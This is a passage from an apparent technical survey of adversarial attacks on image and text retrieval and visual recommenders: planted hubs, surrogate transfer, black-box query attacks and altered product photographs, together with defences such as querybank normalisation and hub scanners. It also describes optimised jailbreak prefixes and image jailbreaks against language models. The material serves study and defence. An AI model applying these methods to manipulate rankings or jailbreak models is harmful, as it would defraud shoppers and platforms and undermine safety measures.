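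Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points uniformly from a cube and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. They measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero when the counts are symmetrical and grows when a few points have much higher counts than the rest. It rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. In three dimensions, a point's count was almost unrelated to its distance from the centre, meaning the average of all the points. In 100 dimensions the rank correlation was −0.87, so the points with the highest counts, called hubs, were mostly those closest to the centre. Points near the centre are closer than average to the others in any number of dimensions, but their advantage grows with the number of dimensions.

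Real data usually form clusters, and in most of the 50 datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, hubs lay near cluster centres rather than near the overall average. Hubness also depended more on how many dimensions the data effectively used than on the length of the embedding. It did not appear when they applied cosine distance to normally distributed points, which lie evenly in all directions around the origin and so have no central direction. Cosine similarity therefore protects a shop only if its embeddings are spread that evenly.

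The effect can be strong in a real recommender. The FM4 Soundpark, an Austrian site where little-known musicians upload songs, listed the five most similar songs for each song. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2022) examined 5,000 of the site's songs and found one that appeared in 393 lists, when the average was five. A third of the songs appeared in none.

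### Making a hub on purpose

A musician who wants more listeners could try to turn a song into a hub. Hoedt and colleagues added faint noise to each song to move it towards the nearest existing hub. They counted the attack as a success if the song then appeared in at least 25 lists, which happened for 44.1% of the songs. The recommender described each song's sound with a fixed formula instead of a trained encoder, so the attack did not depend on a learned representation.

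An attacker doesn't need an existing hub to aim at. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, aim at the average of a sample of queries. If q₁ to q_n are the query embeddings, the target is

c = (1/n) · (q₁/‖q₁‖ + q₂/‖q₂‖ + … + q_n/‖q_n‖)

For any item embedding x, the average cosine similarity to the sample is ‖c‖ cos(x, c). The length of c is fixed, so the attacker can raise the average over all the queries just by turning x towards c. With f as the image encoder, the attacker's problem is

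maximise cos(f(x + δ), c) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is now the original photograph. Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this as it does for a classifier.

The main test used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The gallery to be searched held 5,000 photographs, and the queries were 25,000 captions, each with one correct photograph. Zhang and colleagues took 100 random captions, changed each value in a random photograph by up to 16/255, and added the altered photograph to the gallery. They repeated this 100 times for each of four public encoders that embed images and text in the same space. The table gives the average share of queries for which each photograph came first.

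| Encoder | Correct photograph, no hub | Correct photograph, hub added | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |

In this paper, a hub built from 100 queries came first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions (84.5%) with ImageBind, while the strongest natural hub in the gallery came first for 102. Later work often repeats two figures, 84% of queries and more than 21,000 queries, which both correctly describe this same result.

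The hub still ranked first for 62.8% of queries when the budget was halved to 8/255. Sampling more than 100 captions hardly helped, but aiming at the single most central caption instead of the average cut the hub's share to 11.8%. The average is a better target because it is closer to the queries as a group than any single query is.

The hub often ranks above the correct photograph partly because photographs are not very close to their own captions. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its caption is 0.311, because the encoder places images and text in somewhat separate regions. The hub's average similarity to the captions is 0.392, so a typical caption is closer to the hub than to its own photograph.

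Searches that use a photograph instead of text are harder to attack because images already lie close to other images. In a gallery of 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries with ImageBind. It reached the top ten for 87.7%, but the top ten made up a twentieth of that small gallery.

These results assume that the attacker knows the encoder and has a sample of real queries. When Zhang and colleagues instead built hubs from the captions of a video collection, the hubs ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO queries. Hubs built from descriptions of birds ranked first for 4.8%. A seller could probably do better than 4.8%, because a shop's search box suggests popular queries to anyone who starts typing.

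### Hubs for a single topic

A universal hub, which appears for queries of every kind, has limited value to a seller. People who search for a yellow gift bag are unlikely to buy a kettle just because it ranks first, and they may well report it. A kettle seller gains more from ranking first in searches for kettles.

Zhang and colleagues made such concept-specific hubs by averaging only the queries on one topic. They defined a topic either as all the captions containing a given word or as one of 1,000 clusters of captions with similar embeddings. The word-based hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions on their topic and 0.2% of queries in general. The cluster-based hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster and 8.6% of queries in general. The word-based hubs probably did worse on their own topics because captions that share a word can differ in everything else.

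The starting photographs were random and unrelated to the topic. A kettle seller's photograph would already be close to kettle queries, so it might need a smaller change.

### Corrections for natural hubs

Engineers were already trying to reduce natural hubness before anyone used it for an attack, and some of their corrections also work against planted hubs. Hoedt and colleagues tested Mutual Proximity, which treats two songs as close only if the distance between them is unusually small for both songs. A hub is close to many songs, so its distance to most of them is not unusually small for the hub. The correction reduced the number of natural hubs among the 5,000 songs from 202 to 3.

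In a further test, the attacker knew about the defence. One version of the attack used the old method but continued until the song became a hub under the corrected distances, and it succeeded for 2.5% of songs. Another version aimed directly at the corrected distance and succeeded for 0.4%, or for 5.7% when the attacker did not try to keep the noise quiet. But these tests measured only how many lists a song entered, so they don't show whether an attacker could still get a song into a few chosen lists.

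For text searches over images, Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation. This method keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of an item that is close to many of them:

corrected score = exp(βs) / (exp(βp₁) + exp(βp₂) + … + exp(βp_m))

Here, s is the item's similarity to the current query, p₁ to p_m are its similarities to the m closest queries in the bank, and β sets the strength of the correction. The method applies the correction only when the top-ranked item has also ranked highly for a query in the bank.

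The correction reduced the share of queries for which universal hubs ranked first from 85.1% to 0%. Word-based hubs still ranked first for 22.9% of their target queries, and cluster-based hubs for 95.3%. None of these hubs had been designed to evade the correction.

Concept-specific hubs survive the correction because they look much like good search results. A universal hub is close to bank queries about kettles, gift bags and garden chairs, so the denominator is large and its score falls. A kettle hub is close only to the kettle queries, as an excellent kettle listing would be. The correction is weak if the bank contains few kettle queries, and adding more also lowers the scores of genuine kettle listings.

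The correction also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to redo it whenever a seller adds or changes an item. If the operator updates it once a night, new hubs go uncorrected until the next update. With a faster version of the method, universal hubs still ranked first for 3.3% of queries and appeared in the top ten for 45.2%.

### Scanning for planted hubs

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe a scanner that looks for hubs in an index so that staff can examine them. It runs thousands of sample queries and scores each item on several signals:

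- The main signal is how often the item appears in the results, with more weight for high positions and close matches. The scanner compares this count with the median, which a few extreme hubs can't distort.
- Another is how evenly the item's appearances are spread across clusters of unrelated queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, universal hubs scored 0.92 and topic-specific ones 0.06.
- The scanner also adds noise to the queries and checks whether the item still appears, since a centrally placed hub should.
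- Further scores cover appearances within one topic and appearances for queries of a different type, such as an image that keeps turning up for text.

In two image galleries of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted universal hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the hubs. The top twenty included all ten, along with ten false alarms.

Topic-specific hubs were harder to find. When Habler and colleagues planted ten of them alongside 15 harmless universal hubs, the harmless ones filled the top ten and the scan found none of the topic-specific ones. Repeating the scan with queries from the targeted topic alone found all ten. An operator wouldn't know which topic was targeted and would have to scan them all. A shop with 1,000 product categories that checked ten items in each would have to examine 10,000 listings per scan.

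To estimate false alarms, they also scanned a million ordinary web passages. Only one in a thousand scored above 5, while planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17. However, the planted hubs were scored in the small galleries, so the comparison doesn't show how a hub hidden among the million passages would score.

The planted hubs may also have been unusually easy to detect, because Habler and colleagues optimised the embeddings directly instead of finding photographs that produce them. An altered photograph can't always reach the ideal position, so its hub would probably be less extreme and less effective. The researchers did not test attackers who know about the scanner, who could accept appearing in fewer searches to make detection harder. Detection also became less accurate as hubs made up more of the collection. On a set of computer code, the main signal separated hubs from ordinary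 items perfectly when hubs were at most 2% of the items, but at 10% its accuracy score fell to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers consider such large attacks unlikely, but a marketplace could face one if many sellers used the same optimisation tool.

### Hubs in product search

A shop's catalogue is harder to attack than these galleries. An MS COCO caption has one correct photograph among 5,000 varied scenes, but a search for "small gift bag yellow" among Target's 8 million products may have hundreds of good matches, and the hub has to outrank all of them to come first. Neither hubness paper tests an attack on a catalogue of that size. Target's system also gives the title more weight than the photograph, so altering the photograph changes only part of the product's embedding.

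How vulnerable a system is also depends on its encoder. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) attacked systems that search images of document pages. With the CLIP-L encoder, one altered image ranked first for every query, but with two newer encoders it never ranked first, though it sometimes reached the top five.

Shops that rank by dot product are also vulnerable in another way, at least in principle, because an item with a long embedding could become a hub if that embedding points even roughly towards many queries.

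In a shop with several ranking stages, a later stage can still push down a hub that reaches the first list of candidates. A cross-encoder, for instance, processes the query and the candidate together instead of comparing two separate embeddings, so it may detect that a kettle doesn't match a query for a gift bag. The available tests of this use text. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries. A cross-encoder reduced this to 73.2%, and adding keyword matching reduced it to 67.3%.

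Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found a much larger drop. They planted documents to make a language model give a chosen answer. Earlier attacks achieved this for 84–96% of queries in a simple system, but for only 12–37% when the system also split documents into short passages and reordered them with a second model. An attack designed for all the stages succeeded for about 90%. In one test, its success rate fell from 92% to 56% when they removed the part aimed at the second model.

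These results suggest that a later stage in a shop's search will remove many universal hubs, because they are irrelevant to most of the queries that retrieve them. Target's search has no such stage. A concept-specific hub is harder to remove in any shop, because a kettle that appears for kettle searches passes every relevance check. To rank it lower, the later stage would have to compare its quality with that of other kettles, using evidence that the photograph can't directly change, such as purchases or returns.

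## How can an attacker reach a model whose workings are hidden?

A seller who can't run projected gradient descent (PGD) on a shop's hidden model can instead build the altered photograph on a surrogate model and hope for transfer, meaning that the attack also works on the shop's model. The shop gets no advance warning, but the seller can't tell whether the attack will work. The seller can also submit many slightly different photographs to the shop's model and learn from its responses which changes help, though this can take hundreds or thousands of attempts.

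### Transfer from a surrogate

An attack built on one surrogate is usually much less effective on other models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports tests of encoders on finding the right caption for a photograph. PGD succeeded in 95% of cases on the encoder used to build the attack, but in only 22% to 34% on three others. A stronger method, which also altered the captions, succeeded in 63% to 87% of cases on those three.

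PGD exploits anything that works on the surrogate, including quirks of its particular weights. Attackers can reduce this problem by using several surrogates at once. With K surrogate encoders f₁ to f_K, a photograph x and a target text y, such as "small gift bag yellow", they look for the change δ that minimises the average distance to the target:

L(δ) = (1/K) · [ (1 − cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(y))) + … + (1 − cos(f_K(x + δ), f_K(y))) ]

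Averaging over several encoders favors changes that exploit something they all have in common, because those changes improve every term in the average instead of just one. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) used this average with public encoders from the OpenCLIP family. The altered images fooled a classifier based on ImageBind every time and one based on AudioCLIP 90% of the time. But ImageBind's image encoder started from the weights of CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, so the public encoders were closely related to that target. Direct transfer succeeded only 3% of the time on Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon whose design is secret.

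Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, feed the image encoder's output into a language model, so an attack on the encoder must also change the language model's output. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that such models would describe them wrongly. With a single CLIP surrogate, they succeeded for 55% of photographs on LLaVA (which uses a very similar encoder), 39% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41% on InternVL3. For commercial models, they used three CLIP surrogates and varied the input randomly during the attack. The success rates were 80% on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% on GPT-5.4.

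They also examined why earlier attacks transferred less well, by comparing which patches of a photograph mattered most to each model. They took the top fifth of patches for the surrogate and for LLaVA, and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.11, about the same as for two random choices. Patches chosen for their connection to the photograph's caption overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.22, so the new attack concentrates on those. It succeeded on LLaVA 55% of the time, compared with 46% for the best earlier attack. Part of the gain may come from larger changes to the picture, because the method treats its budget of 8/255 as an average over the whole picture and allows more in the chosen areas.

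In these tests, any wrong description counted as a success, but a seller needs a particular result. Qian and Kang (2026) attempted this harder task in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, altering product photographs to make a model choose an expensive item when the user had asked for the cheapest. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 13% of 200 scenarios with one surrogate and 41% with an ensemble of surrogates. The test was simplified, in that the attacker knew the page layout and the model made a single choice.

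### Models with rotated features

It may seem odd that attacks transfer at all, since two networks trained separately can represent the same product by completely different numbers. Stevinson and colleagues offer an explanation based on the angles between features. The best attack on their simple network was δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_target − w_source), where W is the network's input matrix and the w's are its class directions. Suppose a second network has the same features, but with all their directions rotated together by a matrix Q. Its best attack is

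(QW)ᵀ(Qw_target − Qw_source) = WᵀQᵀQ(w_target − w_source) = Wᵀ(w_target − w_source)

The rotation cancels out because QᵀQ is the identity matrix for any rotation Q. The best change to the input depends only on how the features overlap, and a rotation doesn't change those overlaps. A seller's surrogate therefore doesn't need to produce the same embeddings as the shop's model, as long as its features overlap in the same way.

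Separately trained networks don't always arrange their features the same way. Stevinson and colleagues argue that training tends to keep features that often appear together from interfering with each other. If the features in the data are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and each network ends up with one by chance. Correlations between features rule out some of these arrangements.

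To test this, they used three kinds of data for their artificial classification task and, for each kind, trained networks that differed only in their random seed. They then built attacks on one network and tried them on another, using 45 pairs of seeds for each kind of data.

| Data | Effect on the arrangement of features | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | Differs from network to network | 5% |
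| Classes linked in pairs | Partners at right angles, the rest free | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes linked all the way round a circle | Nearly the same apart from rotation | 98% |

If the second network's features are arranged differently, a change that pushed several overlapping features the way the attacker wanted in the first network can push some of them the wrong way.

The networks in each pair had the same design and the same kind of training data, a match that a seller could not normally arrange. The main experiments also measured transfer only in the artificial task. For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that the overlaps between classes were similar across seeds, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The explanation depends on this similarity, but the comparison did not test transfer. Shopping data also contain strong correlations, since people who buy a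 kettle often buy a toaster. Two encoders trained on such data might therefore arrange these products similarly, but no experiment reported here tested that.

### Attacks that skip the input

Rotating the embedding space can defeat an attack on the embedding itself, even when it doesn't affect an attack on the input. Suppose a feature points along (1, 0) in one model and along (0, 1) in another, whose embedding space is rotated by a quarter turn. Changing the pixels that activate this feature raises its value in both models. Adding (0.5, 0) directly to the embedding raises the feature's value by 0.5 in the first model but doesn't change it in the second.

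Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved this for pairs of networks that give identical outputs but represent their inputs differently. If the representations differ by a random rotation in H dimensions, a change crafted in the first network's representation affects the second on average about √(2/(πH)) times as much, ignoring sign. For an embedding of 512 numbers, that is 3.5%, and the effect is as likely to work against the attacker as for them.

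Their experiments mostly agree with the proof. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random seeds. Adversarial changes to the images were almost as effective on the other classifiers, while changes to the internal representations mostly did not transfer. With language models, they optimised a prefix of 80 embeddings that made a model comply with harmful requests. The prefix rarely worked on independently developed models, but it often worked across 13 versions of one Llama model, each with different further training. The internal representations of any two of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

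Gupta and colleagues argue that this limit applies to many vision-language models even when the attacker changes the input, as a seller does by uploading an altered photograph. In these models, a small adapter translates the image encoder's output for the language model. Each model's adapter does this differently, so an altered photograph acts like a change to the language model's internal representation. This would explain why two earlier teams failed to transfer image jailbreaks (pictures that make a model answer harmful requests) between such models. Text attacks transferred better. Gupta and colleagues optimised a string of text on two vision-language models at a time and tried it on 14 others, where its success rate ranged from zero to 100%.

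The high success rates on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 may not contradict this account, because those attacks had a different goal. They sought a wrong description, which only requires the altered photograph to corrupt the information that reaches the language model, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model write a particular kind of answer. The difficulty of jailbreaking could therefore explain some of the failures that Gupta and colleagues attribute to the adapter. Their explanation matters more for shopping agents than for product search, because a search engine that compares embeddings has no adapter.

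### Learning from the target's responses

An attacker who can see the target's score s for a photograph x can estimate the gradient by experiment. The simplest way is to change one input value by a small amount h and see how the score responds:

∂s/∂x_i ≈ ( s(x + h·e_i) − s(x) ) / h

Here e_i is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, so only one value changes. A single PGD step on a photograph with 150,528 values takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered photograph. More efficient methods change many values at once but typically still need tens of thousands of queries.

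Starting with a surrogate makes this search easier. Zhang, Jha and colleagues altered images using public encoders, then tried random changes on Titan and kept those that brought the embedding closer to the target. This raised the success rate from 3% to 42%. At Amazon's price of $0.00006 per query, attacking 100 images cost $108 to $126, which works out at roughly 18,000 to 21,000 queries per image. A little over a dollar per image is cheap for a seller, but Titan's feedback is unusually good because it returns the embedding itself, which lets the attacker calculate the exact distance to any target.

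Other systems reveal only a decision, such as whether an order went through. The attacker can then move the input in one direction until the decision changes, measure the distance, and look for a direction that requires a shorter one. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports that gradients from surrogates also improve this search. In a test against CLIP, adding surrogates helped even though they had been trained very differently from CLIP.

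### 640 photographs of one product

Most shops show customers an order of products without the scores behind it. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, designed an attack for this situation. They assumed that the recommender uses a publicly available image encoder, in this case a ResNet that turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and that only the part after the encoder is secret. The gradient then splits in two:

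∂s/∂p = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂p

where p is the photograph and f is the encoder's output. The attacker can compute the second factor at home, so only the effect of the 2,048 numbers on the score remains unknown.

To estimate the gradient of the score, the attacker makes several slightly different versions of the photograph, runs each through the encoder, uploads it and notes how the score changes. Each upload gives one equation for the gradient. Suppose, for example, that the encoder produces only two numbers. One version changes them by 0.02 and 0.01 and raises the score by 0.05, while another changes them by 0.01 and −0.01 and raises the score by 0.01. The only gradient that fits both results is (2, 1), so the first number has twice as much influence as the second. If there are fewer uploads than numbers in the encoder's output, many gradients fit, and the attacker chooses the shortest.

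If the attacker can see only ranks, they replace the score with 1 − r/N, where r is the product's rank and N is the number of products. The difference in scale from the real scores hardly matters because each step uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel. The method needs small changes to the photograph to change the rank. That is likely among hundreds of thousands of products, but in a list of 60 kettles, many of the test photographs would probably leave the rank unchanged.

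The attack is harder when a shop shows only the top of its list. The attacker opens an account that imitates the targeted user but has one extra item in its history, chosen so that the product appears among the items shown. The attacker estimates the gradient for that account and corrects for the extra item.

Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on two Amazon datasets, one with 455,412 items of clothing, shoes and jewellery and the other with 224,852 electronics products. They attacked two recommenders, VBPR, which combines purchase patterns with image features, and DeepStyle, which also uses product categories. For each test they picked 100 random pairs of a user and a product, and made 640 test uploads, 32 for each of 20 steps. The table gives the share of pairs in which the product reached the user's top 20. Almost none of the products were in the top 20 before the attack.

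| What the attacker knows | Clothing, VBPR | Clothing, DeepStyle | Electronics, VBPR | Electronics, DeepStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (white-box) | 91% | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Scores | 58% | 52% | 27% | 29% |
| Full ranking | 53% | 54% | 27% | 29% |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

Attackers who saw ranks instead of scores did about as well, so a shop gains little by hiding its scores if it shows the whole ranking. Hiding most of the ranking usually helped more, but for VBPR on electronics the attacker with less information did better. The partial-ranking attack also follows a different procedure and uses extra accounts, so the differences in results may not be due only to how much the attacker could see.

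The electronics results also show that an attack can work on features that contribute little to the recommendations, since adding images improved the recommender's accuracy by only 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing. A cruder attack, which replaced a product's photograph with that of the most popular item in its category, failed for both. It raised the product by thousands of places on average, but almost never into anyone's top 20.

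More test uploads per step generally gave a better gradient, but with 2,048 per step, enough to solve the equations exactly, the attack failed because the solution overfitted those particular test photographs. The attack reached a hit rate of about 50% with either 64 uploads per step over 8 steps (512 in total) or 16 per step over 15 steps (240 in total). The second option needs fewer uploads but leaves more noise in the photograph. Cohen and colleagues stopped at 20 steps because noise became noticeable in plain backgrounds after that. Each step could change a pixel value by one brightness level out of 255, so the total change could reach 20/255, more than twice the limit in many image experiments.

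### Public encoders, upload limits and personalised results

The attack by Cohen and colleagues needs only hundreds of uploads because the encoder is public. If the shop trained its own encoder, the seller would have to either work with all the pixels or hope that a surrogate's gradients are close enough. Training a public encoder further may protect the shop less than that, if image encoders behave like the Llama models whose representations stayed similar after such training. Gupta and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the representations of large models are becoming more alike as the models grow, so attacks would transfer more easily even between encoders with no common origin.

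Limits on uploads could greatly slow the seller down. Cohen and colleagues ran the recommenders themselves, so each new photograph could take effect at once. If a shop updates its index once a night and the seller tests one photograph a day, 640 uploads would take 21 months, and even 240 would take eight. Meanwhile, the product's own sales and changes to rival listings would also affect its rank, so the seller would struggle to isolate each photograph's effect. Duplicate listings would allow several tests at once, but they would have different sales histories and might look suspicious. Limits on searches matter less in this attack, since the seller only has to check the ranking after each upload. Neither kind of limit stops a pure transfer attack, which needs only one upload.

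A product has no single rank to improve, because results are personalised. A seller attacking a particular user has to know that person's history and copy it into a new account, which few sellers could do. Cohen and colleagues tried to reach a group by inventing one user whose history contained a single product, such as a certain shoe, and measured the effect on real users who had bought it. This worked less well than copying an individual's history.

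Reaching everyone was harder still. The researchers invented 200 users with one random item each and tried to raise the product's score for each user in turn, but a change that raised it for one often lowered it for many others. They did better by concentrating on users for whom the product already ranked fairly high. When the attacker could see only the top 1% of each ranking, the product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of real users, or roughly 2,000 of the 127,055 in the clothing data. The attacker sees only the invented users' lists, so can't check whether real shoppers see the product.

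## How can an altered product image raise an item's rank?

A photograph's effect on a product's rank depends on how the recommender uses it. The photograph is one influence among several for a product with a long sales record, but it may be almost the only one for a cold-start item, which has little or no interaction history.

### The photograph's part in the score

Many attack studies use VBPR as a target, including the black-box attack by Cohen and colleagues. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, give its score for user u and item i, which in the notation used so far is

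s(u, i) = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u·γ_i + θ_u·(E f(x_i))

The first two terms are the same for every item a user sees, so they don't affect the ranking. The term β_i is a general bonus or penalty for the item, and γ_u·γ_i measures how well the item fits the user's past choices. In the last term, the matrix E condenses the photograph's embedding f(x_i) into a shorter list of numbers, and θ_u represents the user's visual taste.

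Suppose an established kettle's score is 2.0, with 0.9 from β_i, 0.7 from its fit with a user's past choices and 0.4 from its photograph. A new kettle with an equally good photograph also gets 0.4 from it, but little from the other two terms, because training has never adjusted its β_i or γ_i. If the seller alters the photograph so that it contributes 2.1, the new kettle overtakes the old one. The same change would also add 1.7 to the established kettle's score, but that kettle has a sales record, which can lower its score if the product is poor. On a site such as Tradesy, where people sell second-hand clothes one piece at a time, nearly every item is new to the model.

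Photographs often add little to a recommender's accuracy. *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?* (2025) tested 14 recommenders by replacing their text or image embeddings with constants or noise. In most cases text alone did about as well as text and images together, while images alone did not, and VBPR gained little from either. Attackers can still exploit photographs that add little to accuracy, as the attacks on electronics by Cohen and colleagues showed.

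### Changing the label or moving the embedding

In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) attacked the encoder as a classifier. They took photographs from a category that the recommender rarely showed, such as socks, and altered them until the classifier labelled them as a category that the recommender showed often, such as running shoes. They tested the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD) on two fashion datasets, and reported that the recommendation lists changed while people judged the photographs as before.

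This approach is weak because VBPR uses the image's embedding, not its label. An embedding can cross the boundary between "sock" and "running shoe" and still be far from those of the running shoes that sell. This difference between label and embedding also makes defense harder. Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, found that hardening the encoder did little to protect the recommender that relied on it.

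Liu and Larson repeated the label attack on cold-start items. The target class was T-shirts for the Amazon men's clothing dataset and suits for Tradesy. They tested three recommenders and two attack methods on each dataset, and the hit rate at 5 fell in seven of the twelve combinations. The largest gain was 1.8 percentage points.

### Insider, expert and semantic attacks

Liu and Larson then aimed directly at the ranking, with three attacks that need different amounts of knowledge.

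The insider attack assumes that the attacker has the encoder and the embeddings of all users. For VBPR, it looks for the change δ that maximises the total score over all users:

Σ_u θ_u·(E f(x + δ)) = (Σ_u θ_u)·(E f(x + δ))

The right-hand side shows that the attacker needs only the sum of the users' tastes, and must move the photograph's embedding in that direction. A hub built from the average of many queries works similarly. For a second recommender, DVBPR, the attack maximises the sum of the exponentiated scores. This gives more weight to users whose scores for the item are already high, and who are therefore closest to seeing it in their top five.

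The expert attack needs the encoder and one popular item, which Liu and Larson call the hook. They used Levi's 501 jeans for Amazon and a grey coat for Tradesy. The attacker minimises the distance between the two embeddings:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_hook)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The semantic attack requires only the hook, in this case the jeans. The seller pastes a small picture of them beside the shoes for sale and adds a line such as "match your jeans". The attack uses no hidden noise and can work on any recommender that uses image content.

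Liu and Larson tested these attacks on 1,000 cold-start items from each dataset, meaning items that no user had interacted with. For each user, a conventional recommender picked 1,000 candidates from past interactions. Liu and Larson added one cold-start item and one item the user had actually chosen, and a visual recommender ranked all 1,002. They tested VBPR, DVBPR and AlexRank as the visual recommender. DVBPR trains its own encoder and scores items only by θ_u·f(x_i), while AlexRank ranks items higher when their photographs are close to those of the user's earlier choices. The table gives the hit rate at 5, with a perturbation budget of 32/255 for the insider and expert attacks.

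| Photograph | Amazon, AlexRank | Amazon, VBPR | Amazon, DVBPR | Tradesy, AlexRank | Tradesy, VBPR | Tradesy, DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.22% | 0.11% |
| Insider attack | 82.96% | 26.78% | 72.11% | 93.99% | 7.83% | 27.11% |
| Expert attack | 0.36% | 1.50% | 6.46% | 0.02% | 0.48% | 3.84% |
| Semantic attack | 0.17% | 0.27% | 1.81% | 0.00% | 0.48% | 0.05% |

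The insider figures are an upper bound, since sellers don't have a shop's user embeddings. The expert figures for VBPR are more realistic, because VBPR can run on a public encoder. The 6.46% hit rate for DVBPR is more than three times that of the items users had actually chosen (1.95%), but achieving it seems to require the shop's own trained encoder.

Even the semantic attack put shoes or shirts into the top five recommendations for about 580 more Amazon users with DVBPR. On Tradesy, it made results worse with two of the three recommenders. Liu and Larson attribute the weaker results there to the grey coat, which was popular in the sales data but had a low hit rate. A seller who imitates a bestseller's photograph can easily make the same mistake, because in VBPR the bestseller may rank highly because of its β_i and γ_i, which the seller's item does not gain from a similar photograph.

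An item's average score doesn't reliably show whether an attack succeeded. With VBPR on Tradesy, the insider attack was designed to raise the item's average score but lowered it, while the hit rate rose from 0.22% to 7.83%. This can happen because an item enters some users' top five if those users score it very highly, even if the rest score it lower than before.

These hit rates also depend on the cold-start item being in every user's shortlist. Liu and Larson argue that platforms insert new items into lists to collect their first interactions. If a platform instead made new items compete for a place on the shortlist, fewer users would see the altered photograph.

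The semantic attack doesn't clearly fit the definition of an adversarial input. A photograph of a model wearing the shoes with popular jeans is ordinary advertising, and it may help a buyer who wants to know how they look together. Pasting the same jeans into a picture of a kettle would not help the buyer.

### Smaller changes and shorter embeddings

A budget of 32/255 lets each colour value change by up to an eighth of its range, which can leave visible marks. Liu and Larson think a seller might still avoid detection because large platforms can't inspect every photograph by hand. They also tested smaller budgets on 100 of the items.

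With a budget of 4/255, the insider attack still had a hit rate of 29% on VBPR for Amazon, compared with 36% at the full budget. The hit rate on DVBPR depended much more on the budget, rising from 0.5% at 4/255 to 4% at 8/255, 37% at 16/255 and 70% at 32/255. The expert attack on VBPR also needed a larger budget to raise the hit rate, which was 0.18% for the unaltered photographs, 0.08% at 4/255 and 1.67% at 32/255.

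Liu and Larson also shortened the embeddings, from 100 numbers to as few as 20 for VBPR and 10 for DVBPR, and attacked each version with the same number of iterations and the same learning rate. Shorter embeddings seemed more vulnerable. This only indirectly supports the superposition account, because they did not measure how much the features overlapped, and shortening an embedding also changes other things about a recommender.

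### Diffusion models and user histories

Later attacks try to avoid the noisy look of a large perturbation. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used guided diffusion. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures step by step, and an attacker can steer those steps towards a desired embedding. The result should then look like an ordinary photograph. According to *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 attack sorts images into clusters and moves the target's features towards those of the most popular item in its own cluster. Moving a picture of shoes towards similar shoes should require a smaller change than moving it towards a pair of jeans.

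Ling and colleagues combine a diffusion model with users' histories. Their attacker doesn't know the recommender or its encoder, but has the interaction histories of 10% of users and the photographs of the items in them. The attack works as follows:

1. A graph network learns an embedding for each known user from the items they chose and the look of those items.
2. A second network turns these embeddings into a perturbation of the compressed form in which the diffusion model represents a picture.
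3. The diffusion model adds random noise and the perturbation, then reconstructs the photograph.
4. Training adjusts the second network so that the new photograph keeps its meaning and structure while its features, as measured by a public encoder, move closer to the users' embeddings.

On VBPR with the Amazon data, the altered photographs had a hit rate at 5 of 2.05%, compared with 0.24% for the best earlier attack tested, which copies the visual style of popular items. On DVBPR, the new attack's hit rate was only 0.11%. To test how visible the changes were, Ling and colleagues showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of photographs for five seconds each and asked them to pick the original. They report that their altered photographs were harder to tell from the originals than those of the other attacks.

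The user histories may contribute little to the attack. When Ling and colleagues switched off the perturbation, so that the diffusion model only redrew the photograph, the hit rate on VBPR was still 0.82%, more than three times that of the best rival. They give no hit rate for the original photographs, so the gain from the complete attack is unknown. When they prepared the attack with data from Tradesy and used it on Amazon's items, the hit rate was 1.88%, almost as high as with Amazon's own histories. They interpret this as successful transfer, but it also suggests that the attacker hardly needs to know the tastes of the shop's own users.

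### What survives an upload

A platform rarely shows a photograph exactly as the seller uploaded it. It may resize the picture, crop it and save it again as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to save space. Since a perturbation often consists of fine detail, these steps could remove it by accident.

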